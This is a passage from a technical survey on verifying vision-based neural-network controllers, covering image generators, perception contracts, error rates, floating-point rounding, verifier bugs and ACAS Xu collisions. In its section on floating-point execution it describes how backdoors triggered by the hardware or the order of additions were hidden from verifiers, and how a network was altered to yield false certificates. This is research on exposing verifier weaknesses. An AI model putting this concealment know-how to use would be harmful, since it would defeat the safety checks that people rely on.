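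Verifiers of image networks usually start from a stored image and allow small changes to its pixels. This covers noise but not a skid mark or a change in lighting. To prove anything about the whole control loop, engineers have to make an assumption about the camera or the network that reads its images, and that assumption may be false.

### Too many images or too few

A false assumption does a different kind of harm from lost precision. Take the earlier loop with one state, where next x = x + u, and let the controller use an estimate of x that is off by at most E. With u equal to −0.5 times the estimate,

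|next x| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.5E.

The state therefore stays between −1 and 1 if E is at most 1.

Suppose the real error never exceeds 0.8, but the verifier allows for errors up to 1.2. Its bound after one step is 1.1, so the proof fails even though the system is safe. A tighter analysis of the errors would recover this lost precision.

Now suppose the verifier assumes an error of at most 0.8, but the real error can reach 1.2. The proof succeeds with a bound of 0.9 on the state, but the real state can reach 1.1. The proof is valid, because it shows only that the state stays in range if the error does. Refining the bounds cannot reveal the problem, because every refined bound rests on the same assumption. Only evidence from outside the proof, such as tests or monitoring, can reveal it.

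### Replacing the camera with an image generator

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) proposed replacing the camera with an image generator and tested this method on a taxiing aircraft. Cai and colleagues later used the method on the same aircraft. Katz and Corso's training data were 10,000 flight-simulator images, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway.

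They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from the training images. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for other differences between images, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128, and existing closed-loop methods can analyse this network.

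Using 16,384 cells, Katz and colleagues proved that an aircraft starting within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of straight ahead gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds. The reachable set then stops changing, so the result holds for all later times. For some starting states near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, they could not determine whether it stays on the runway throughout.

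The proof covers only generated images, so they estimated how much it leaves out by calculating the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. This exposed a bad generator that drew only the gaps between the centre-line dashes, and they used a better one for the proof. However, a real image that is close to a generated one but not identical is still outside the proof. To cover it, the verifier would have to allow pixel changes around every generated image, which they left to future work.

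They also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 after their first verification results, because the generator often produced flawed images near the limits. The distances hardly changed, so this was probably reasonable. But it also made the proof easier by leaving fewer images to cover, and the method doesn't determine how far an engineer may narrow the range.

### Better verification and better images

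Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, used the same image generator as Cai and colleagues and settled all 3,868 cells that the earlier work had left inconclusive for the braking car at its highest control rate. They found 3,867 safe and one unsafe, so lost precision caused nearly all the inconclusive verdicts.

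More than half of the proofs by Akinwande and colleagues relied on backward analysis, which starts from the collision states and finds the earlier states that could lead to them. If the reachable set at some intermediate step contains none of those earlier states, the car is safe. Joining control steps, the main technique of Cai and colleagues, settled only three cells, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why it helped so little.

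They also trained a new kind of generator, a "world model" whose extra inputs represent physical quantities such as lighting. A proof then covers a stated range of physical conditions, whereas the extra inputs of a GAN have no clear meaning. The table compares the generators. The similarity scores are for images kept out of training, and a score of 1 means the images are identical.

| Generator | Parameters | Similarity | Proved safe | Unsafe | Unresolved |
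|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | 430,000 | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Greyscale world model | 30,000 | 0.713 | – | – | – |
| Colour GAN | 3.86 million | 0.489 | out of memory | – | – |
| Colour world model | 29,000 | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The only complete result is therefore for the generator with the least realistic images, a greyscale GAN that gets the average brightness of the scene about right but loses its structure. Settling all 10,000 cells took 1,043 GPU-hours, and the result establishes much more about a car that sees these generated images than about one with a real camera.

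The colour world model is more faithful, and Akinwande and colleagues had analysed only three of its unresolved cells. However, they replaced the benchmark's perception network with a simpler one, which raised the average error in distance readings from 0.17 to 0.38 metres. In about 10 GPU-hours, they could verify 120 cells with the simpler network but only 10 with the original.

During verification, the lighting in the world model may change at every control step, 20 times a second, although it stayed constant within each training run. This adds image sequences that would hardly ever occur, which can only reduce precision. Images that the model generates incorrectly or never generates are a more serious problem, because they can make the conclusion false for the real car. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that their model matches a real camera, and all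 their images come from a simulator.

Other recent generators make different compromises. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a world model that draws one image for each state, which is easier to verify but omits all variation between images of the same state. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) connect a different type of generator to the controller but leave adding the plant to future work. The method in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) still needs fairly low-resolution greyscale images.

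### Working out which errors are harmless

A proof can also leave out the camera and the perception network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the assume-guarantee rule with the controller and aircraft as M₁ and the camera and network as M₂. It computes the weakest assumption about M₂ that keeps M₁ safe. The network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and estimates an aircraft's position and heading for an experimental Boeing taxiing system. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and point within 35 degrees of straight ahead.

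The simplest model has three bands for position (left, middle and right) and three for heading. In every state, the network can report any of the nine combinations, however wrong. The algorithm works backwards from the states that break a safety rule and forbids each report that would lead to such a state.

Suppose the aircraft is in the right-hand band and points to the right. Only a left turn is safe, and three reports from the network make the controller turn left: "right, pointing right", which is correct, "middle, pointing right" and "right, pointing straight". The network can therefore safely misreport the band as the middle one or the heading as straight, but not both at once.

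This is much less demanding than accuracy. If the two errors are independent, error rates measured on 11,108 images imply that in this state TaxiNet gets both bands right only 31% of the time but gives one of the three safe reports 74% of the time. The other 26% of its reports are unsafe, which is far too many for an aircraft at the edge of a taxiway.

The assumptions stay small even with finer bands. With 101 position bands, the network has 303 possible reports, and the model of controller and aircraft has 92,709 states. The assumption has only 301 states, and computing it took 82 seconds.

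Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy the assumption, so they propose checking it during operation with a monitor. The monitor has no access to the true position, so they compute a stricter assumption that depends only on the reports. If a report violates this assumption, the system aborts. A model checker confirmed that the monitored model never breaks either safety rule. However, the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. A taxiing aircraft can abort by stopping, but an aircraft in flight cannot.

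The monitor's guarantee also depends heavily on the model of the aircraft. In the model, the aircraft starts from a known position and each command has exactly one result. The sequence of reports determines the commands, and the commands determine the true position, so the monitor in effect tracks the aircraft's position even if the camera-based reports are wrong. Wind or a slippery surface could make the real aircraft drift from this calculated position, in which case the assumption about the aircraft would fail even though the assumption about the network still held.

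### Learning a contract from sample images

A perception contract lists which estimates are acceptable for each true state. The magazine Nautilus compares it to knowing that a speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour, so a driver who keeps the reading 5 below the limit will not speed. The permitted error usually varies with the state. A car in the middle of its lane can tolerate a larger error than one at the edge.

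Suppose an invariant proves the system safe when its state estimates are perfect. An estimate is acceptable in a given state if acting on it keeps the system within the invariant. The set of all acceptable pairs of true state and estimate can be too complicated to write down, so researchers look for a simpler subset that still contains the network's estimates on sample images, each paired with its true state.

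In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) did this for LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in colour images of 512 × 256 pixels. They divided the car's positions and headings into cells. In each cell, they fitted a linear formula to the network's typical estimate to correct for any consistent bias. An optimiser then found a radius around that estimate within which every error is safe.

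The system is provably safe when this contract replaces the network. Hsieh and colleagues then measured precision, their term for how often the real network's estimates fall inside the contract. In the finest grid, several cells scored above 90%. Scores were close to zero near the centre of the lane because the invariant did not allow the car's tracking error to increase. A perfectly centred car has no error, so even a tiny misjudgement violates the invariant. A weaker invariant, which only keeps the tracking error below a fixed limit, removed these low scores. The remaining low scores were for cars near the edge and pointing outwards, which really are in danger.

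Even a score of 90% is weak for a controller that acts every 0.1 seconds, since about one estimate per second would fall outside the contract. Such an estimate may be harmless, but the proof doesn't cover it. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the score as a probability that the car is safe.

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, replaced the round shapes with decision trees, which can express "or". A learning algorithm proposes a tree that fits the sample images. A solver then looks for an estimate that the tree accepts but that breaks the invariant, and the algorithm uses any such estimate to correct the tree. They trained on 24,144 pairs of true values and estimates, again for LaneNet. In 30 of the 40 regions, all the training estimates were safe. Using the more detailed of their two types of tree, they found contracts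 for all 30 of these regions, covering any speed between 2.5 and 3 metres per second.

The contracts were tested on 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. In the safe regions, the contracts correctly separated acceptable from unacceptable estimates about 99.9% of the time. In the other ten regions, the figure was 80% to 89%, depending on the type of tree. Even on some training images from those regions, the network makes mistakes that lead the car off the road, so no true contract could cover everything the network does there.

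Astorga and colleagues say that nobody can formally prove that a perception network meets its contract, because nobody can model the real environment precisely enough. The part that should be provable also has a gap. The solver sometimes returned only false counterexamples, and they then accepted the contract as safe, which they acknowledge is technically not a proof.

Later work uses contracts for other purposes. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces the invariant with a Lyapunov function and looks for the environmental conditions under which a vision-based system remains stable. An operator could then restrict the system to those conditions. The paper applies this method to automated landing under different lighting. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a contract during operation to work out which true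 states could have produced the current observation, then acts on the riskiest of them. This should make the system more cautious when its estimates are uncertain. But whether the network satisfies the contract is still checked only empirically, so a perception error outside the contract could leave the true state out of the set of possible states.

### Using error rates

Another option is to calculate the probability of an accident. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) counted how often TaxiNet reported each band for each true band across 11,108 images. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft pointed roughly straight ahead, TaxiNet classified 67.5% correctly, 30.4% as pointing left and 2.1% as pointing right. These frequencies replace the camera and network in the model. A model checker can then calculate the probability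 that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. The calculation for 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds.

They also added a check that rejects images on which the network's internal activity resembles its activity during past mistakes. About 82% of images pass. Among these, position accuracy rises from 62% to 66% and heading accuracy from 70% to 76%, which lowers the calculated probability of an accident. The system takes another picture after a rejection and aborts after ten rejections in a row. If each picture is rejected independently with probability 0.179, the probability of an abort is about 1 in 30 million. But glare or a dirty lens could spoil all ten pictures, so the real probability may be far higher.

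Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume the sample represents the images the aircraft will encounter and that the distribution of those images does not change. Even if this holds, the measured frequencies are only estimates. They calculated confidence intervals, but could not get beyond four steps within two hours. For these intervals, they also ignored errors that never occurred in the data. None of the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left led to the report "pointing right", but at 95% confidence the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 700.

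Two papers address changes in the environment. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) measures a separate set of error rates for each environmental condition, so that averaging does not hide frequent errors in one condition. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) calculates a worst-case probability that the system meets its specification, then uses data from a deployment setting to check whether that guarantee still holds there.

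## Whether lost precision undermines the guarantee

Verifying a system piece by piece can go wrong in three ways. Engineers may get no guarantee because one of the checks was inconclusive. They may get a weaker guarantee than they wanted, covering fewer starting states, a shorter time or a modified controller. Or they may get a false guarantee, where every tool reports "proved" but the running system can still violate its specification.

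A false guarantee is the most dangerous, since people who believe it stop looking for faults. The argument that lost precision cannot cause one has four premises:

1. Over-approximation can turn a true claim into an inconclusive one, but it cannot turn a false claim into a proved one.
2. Each local proof holds for the network that actually runs.
3. Each component's guarantee implies what the next component assumes.
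4. The local specifications together imply the system's specification.

If all four premises are true and every check succeeds, the system is safe, however much precision the checks lost. Only the first premise is about precision. Any piece-by-piece proof needs the other three, even if it uses no approximation.

### Over-approximation cannot prove a false claim

Let R be the set of outputs that can really occur, A an over-approximation of it, and U the set of forbidden outputs. The proof takes two lines:

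R ⊆ A, so R ∩ U ⊆ A ∩ U.

If A ∩ U is empty, then R ∩ U is empty.

A checker that uses A reports "proved" only if A ∩ U is empty. Since R ⊆ A, making A larger can lose a proof but cannot produce a wrong one. The same holds across a boundary. If the next component computes f, then f(R) ⊆ f(A), so every over-approximation of f(A) also contains f(R).

The guarantee depends on R ⊆ A. An image generator that stands in for a camera may not meet this condition, because real images may lie outside the generated set.

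Lost precision doesn't make a sound checker prove anything false, but the same is true of a checker that always answers "inconclusive". When a result is inconclusive, engineers usually shrink the input region, relax the specification or retrain the network until a proof succeeds. In the 2026 closed-loop competition, for example, CORA proved the pole-on-a-cart benchmark only after its set of starting states had shrunk to less than 3% of the original volume. That proof is valid for a weaker claim, and it becomes a false guarantee only if someone later quotes it without the restriction.

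Changing the controller can do more harm than restricting the claim. In the braking experiment, the controller that acted least often was the easiest to verify, but it crashed from the most starting points.

### What a provable network costs

The best figures on the drawbacks of retraining come from image classifiers. Adversarial training searches for small image changes that cause misclassification and trains the network on them. The resulting networks resist attacks well, but verifiers can prove little about them. Certified training bounds the network's outputs over all permitted changes, usually with intervals, and adjusts the weights so that even the worst output within those bounds gives the right class.

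Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) combine the two in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They train a "teacher" network adversarially, then train a second network of the same design to match the teacher's answers, even on attacked images, while keeping its own interval bounds tight. The table compares the two networks on test images. "Resists attack" is the share of images on which a strong set of attacks failed, and "proved" is the share on which α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change to the image alters the network's correct answer.

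| Images, largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Resists attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.4% | 93.8% | about 0% |
| | Certified | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| | Certified | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| | Certified | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
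| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0% |
| | Certified | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

The loss in accuracy ranges from less than one percentage point on digits to 20 points on CIFAR-10 with the larger changes. The certified networks are also slightly easier to attack in every case except the digits, so an engineer who chooses one accepts somewhat worse behaviour to get a proof. The figure of "about 0%" for the teachers is a rough estimate, because α,β-CROWN tried ten images per teacher and proved none of them safe within 1,000 seconds each. Many of the other images on which attacks failed may be safe but unproved.

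Training networks to be verifiable has been reducing their accuracy by less. For the smaller changes on CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues list an accuracy of 67.5% and a proved share of 56.0% for training with intervals alone. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which also uses an adversarially trained teacher, reports higher accuracy for the larger changes with roughly unchanged robustness. For the smaller changes, a network in the VNN-COMP 2026 benchmarks has an accuracy of 83.5% and a proved share of 66.0%.

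Networks trained with interval bounds usually turn out better than networks trained with linear bounds, even though interval bounds are looser. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier work: tighter bounds make the training problem harder to optimise, and interval training produces networks on which simple bounds are already fairly tight. The loss of precision therefore depends partly on the network, and training can reduce it.

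The share of images proved robust does not reliably show which network is safer. Ladner and colleagues report that a wider version of the VNN-COMP network is more accurate, at 85.4%, but that α,β-CROWN proved only 60.3% of its images robust and ran out of time on another 14.3%. For the narrower network, it proved 66.0% and ran out of time on 6.6%. If all the unfinished cases were safe, the wider network would be robust on 74.6% of images and the narrower one on 72.6%, so the network with more proofs could be the less robust one.

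Small controllers may lose less performance when they are trained to be easier to verify. CORA verified a navigation controller about 180 times faster when the controller was trained with whole sets of states, and the controllers trained with and without these sets both met the specification.

### Whether the proof covers the network that runs

Most verifiers reason about a network that computes with real numbers. The network that runs uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so the computer rounds after every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic,

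2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0,  but  2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 = 1,

because 2²⁴ + 1 has no exact 32-bit representation and rounds to 2²⁴. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions, which can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) warns that such differences are large enough to invalidate many existing safety proofs.

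Jia and Rinard were the first to exploit this problem. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), they searched for inputs almost exactly at the edge of a verified region and found counterexamples to the results of two verifiers. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues showed that an attacker could also exploit rounding errors inside the verifier. They hid a backdoor in a network, and a supposedly complete verifier still reported the network as robust.

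Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built backdoors triggered by the computer the network runs on. One uses a neuron that adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³ and subtracts it. In 64-bit arithmetic, that order gives 512. If the computer starts with 2⁵³ and then adds the ones, rounding removes each of them, and subtracting 2⁵³ leaves 0. The network classifies digits normally when the result is 512 and gives wrong answers when it is 0.

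They attached several such detectors to a digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy, which fell to 0.11% when a backdoor was active. One backdoor was active on a graphics processor when the PyTorch library processed images one at a time, but inactive when it processed ten at once.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers on the networks, in ten configurations. All the verifiers detected the easiest of the backdoors that depend on the order of addition, because their bounds included the bad value. None detected the 512-ones backdoor or one that responds to a change between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The 512-ones backdoor never activated in any environment they tried, so missing it left a gap in the proof but had not yet caused an error. The precision backdoor did activate, so the guarantee for that network was false.

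These networks were designed to deceive, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked how much rounding matters for ordinary networks. The test used a verifier that calculates a limit on how fast the network's scores can change and compares this limit with the top class's lead. The verifier uses exact arithmetic, and its developers had formally proved it correct.

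Murray found false results for ordinary networks, but only when the permitted changes to an image were at least tens of thousands of times smaller than usual. At the usual size, a search found no test image with a false result. Murray then added one million to every value in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the next layer. With real numbers, the two changes almost exactly cancel. But near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so small differences between values are lost. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the verifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network made at least 370 certificates (7.9%) false.

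Rounding is therefore probably a small risk for networks that nobody has tampered with, unless the system operates very close to the limit of its specification. A proof in real arithmetic is not enough if the network comes from an untrusted source.

### The tolerance rule in VNN-COMP

Rounding also makes it hard to tell whether a counterexample is real. Before 2026, the VNN-COMP organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Suppose a network outputs y = x, the input x lies between 0 and 1, and the specification is y ≤ 1. One tool correctly proves the specification. Another offers x = 1.00005 as a counterexample, which the tolerance allows even though it lies outside the input range.

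In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every input to satisfy its constraints exactly. They ran the network on that input with a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software and checked the output:

- If the output violates the specification exactly, the counterexample counts as correct and can prove a rival's "proved" wrong.
- If it violates the specification only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but the counterexample cannot be used against a rival.

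This is fair to the tools, but a false proof may go unpenalised if the network breaks its specification only on some other computer. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software also rounds and that borderline cases have no answer that is valid for every implementation.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

Murray's solution is to include rounding in the proof. Let m be the lead of the top class over another class, L the fastest rate at which that lead can change, and ε the largest permitted change to the input. The real-arithmetic check is m > Lε. Murray's check is

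m > Lε + D,

where D is a bound on how much rounding can affect the comparison for any permitted input. Finding D requires bounding the rounding error layer by layer and ruling out numbers too large for the computer to represent. The new check rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false.

Allowing for rounding loses more precision. The table gives the share of test inputs certified in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray also ran the network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure the sizes of its internal values, and used them to tighten D.

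| Network | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Handwritten characters (EMNIST, 62 classes) | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The loss of precision is small except on CIFAR-10. The method lost nothing with 64-bit arithmetic but could not certify anything with 16-bit arithmetic. Running a small controller in 64-bit arithmetic may therefore be an easy way to avoid most of the loss.

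The older verifier GPUPoly lost much more, because it adds a rounding allowance at every multiplication. Even a version that underestimated the rounding kept only 7% of its correct CIFAR-10 certificates, compared with 77% for Murray's method with measurements.

Murray's theory covers standard rounding and activation functions that add no rounding of their own, such as ReLU. Szász and colleagues expect that any practical solution will need strong assumptions about the computer. If the order of operations is fixed and known, interval bounds computed in the same order and precision are sound. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the orders that give the most extreme results, and they suspect that this search is NP-hard.

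Control engineers can also leave a safety margin for rounding error. The crosswind car is safe if the network's output stays within 1.25 of a target formula. If rounding can change the output by at most 0.001, engineers only need to prove that the real-number version of the network stays within 1.249 of the formula. However, they must also prove the bound on rounding error over the whole input range.

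### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier can also be wrong because of an ordinary programming error. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance in a vision transformer benchmark. The organisers later found that a problem with an external solver had made these results unsound. No other tool had found a counterexample, so the usual comparison between tools did not expose the error.

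Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, made this kind of error easier to detect by training 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. The training made each network misclassify certain chosen inputs by a small margin and resist attacks everywhere else, so that a quick search would miss the chosen inputs. A verifier that reports a property as proved despite one of these counterexamples must have a bug. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the best-known verifiers.

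In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT received 94 penalties and nnenum 58. These figures include missing counterexample files as well as wrong answers, so the number of false proofs may be much lower. But any bug in the verifier can also affect a proof done in parts, and CoVeNN's 95 proofs about divided image networks all depended on NeuralSAT.

Proving a whole verifier correct would be close to impossible, because verifiers are large programs that developers optimise for speed. Cordeiro and colleagues recommend that the verifier output a proof for a much smaller program to check, so that only this proof checker has to be correct.

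For linear constraints, such a proof can be very simple. Suppose a verifier claims that no x and y satisfy

x ≥ 1,  y ≥ 1,  x + y ≤ 1.5.

Adding the first two constraints gives x + y ≥ 2, which contradicts the third. The verifier only needs to supply the multipliers for combining the constraints, here 1 for each, and the checker does the addition. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear constraints has no solution. For a ReLU network, the proof is a tree of case splits with a set of multipliers for each final case. The checker also confirms that the cases cover every possibility.

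Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, built a checker of this kind for Marabou that uses exact arithmetic. They proved that its central step and its rules for splitting cases are correct, but left a proof of the complete checker to future work. On 90 queries about a robot navigation network, the new checker took about 106 seconds per proof, while Marabou's own unverified checker took 0.05 seconds. They attribute much of the difference to data structures chosen to make the checker easier to verify, so a faster version may be possible.

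The proofs can also be very large, since they grow with the number of case splits, as Elboher and colleagues note. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes small certificates for individual steps, which a checker can verify exactly and combine. This would suit a proof built in parts, since each part could supply its own certificate. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls for verified checkers to become part of languages such as Vehicle, whose safety proofs currently rely on the network verifier being correct.

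A proof checker detects mistakes in the verifier's reasoning, but it does not ensure that the proof applies to the network as it runs. Murray's false certificates came from a verifier that was formally proved correct and used exact arithmetic. A complete solution therefore needs both a checked proof and an allowance for rounding.

### Units, scaling and file formats

The third premise can fail even if every tool works perfectly. For example, the crosswind car's contract covers position readings between −3.25 and 3.25 metres, but the network receives a reading of x metres as (x + 4)/8.

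Suppose the engineer who converts these limits by hand divides by 10 instead of 8. The verifier then checks inputs from 0.075 to 0.725, which correspond to readings between −3.4 and 1.8 metres. It may correctly report that the network meets the contract in that range. The theorem prover correctly reports that any controller that meets the full contract keeps the car on the road. But no one has checked the network for readings between 1.8 and 3.25 metres, where it could steer the car off the road.

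Tighter bounds would not reveal the mistake. Lost precision is easier to handle here because the proof fails if a guarantee is too loose to imply the next assumption, provided that a tool checks the implication. The danger comes from links that people check only informally. Vehicle removes some of these by generating the network query and the theorem prover's assumption from the same contract.

File formats can cause similar problems. Ladner and colleagues report that the first version of VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. Two verifiers could therefore interpret the same specification differently. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and standard parsers, but in 2026 some tools still went back to the old format for constructs they did not support.

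Angles also cause trouble. The ACAS Xu networks receive the direction of the intruding aircraft as an angle between −π and π. Both ends of this range mean "directly behind", but as inputs they are as far apart as possible. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes a simulated collision in which the angle jumped from one end to the other a few seconds before impact, and the advisory changed at that moment from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran consider the jump a strong candidate for the cause. A contract about aircraft "nearly behind" has to cover both ends of the range, and a verifier that receives only one interval will check only one of them.

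### When the local specifications do not add up

ACAS Xu is also the clearest example of the fourth premise failing. Its ten open-loop properties have been a standard test for network verifiers since 2017. α,β-CROWN can now prove or disprove all ten, but each concerns only a single advisory. Even if every property were true of every network, that would not prove that the aircraft avoid each other.

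Bak and Tran tested this directly. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory immediately and exactly. They defined a collision as the two aircraft being at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

Their method works backwards from collisions. It divides all collision states into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft are changing height relative to each other. For each group, it computes the states one second earlier that could lead there and keeps those in which the network would give the required advisory. It repeats this until no earlier states remain or until the aircraft are so far apart that the system would not yet have been active. In the second case, it has found a complete path to a collision.

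Bak and Tran round the state to a grid before passing it to the network to make the calculation manageable. A path to a collision might therefore exist only because of the rounding, so they also run each path on the original networks. They found real collisions within a minute.

In one case, the aircraft flies slowly and begins to turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but does not get out of the way in time. A longer detection range might prevent this. In another, the intruder approaches from behind and the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path, but the system turns the aircraft back and causes the collision.

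Random testing could easily have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters when the height difference was constant, and 0.07 when it was changing. Nearly all of these collisions involved a very fast intruder and a very slow aircraft, while the backward method also found collisions at quite different speeds.

The safety proof covers a restricted case in which the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It took 32 minutes. Another collision was found at 964 feet per second. The lower limit is about 680 miles per hour, faster than an airliner normally cruises, so the guarantee excludes most ordinary flight.

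The proof has two other limits. It covers a system that rounds its inputs to the grid, so it would apply to a real aircraft only if the aircraft did the same. It also checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft could pass through the danger zone between checks. Approaching head-on at a combined speed of 2,200 feet per second, they would cross the 1,000-foot-wide zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran explain that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

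Their results concern neural networks made to compress an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so they do not establish that the current system is unsafe. But they show that years of progress on the open-loop properties did not answer the main question of whether the aircraft collide.

VerSAILLE and Vehicle prove the fourth premise by starting from the safety of the whole system and choosing a contract for the network strong enough to imply it. The ten ACAS Xu properties had no such proof.

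Even then, people have to choose the right specification for the whole system. Developers often judge collision-avoidance systems by whether they reduce the number of near-collisions in a large set of simulations. A system can do well on this measure and still steer some aircraft into collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as in the case of the intruder approaching from behind. That is acceptable if the specification requires only fewer collisions, but not if it requires that the system cause none.
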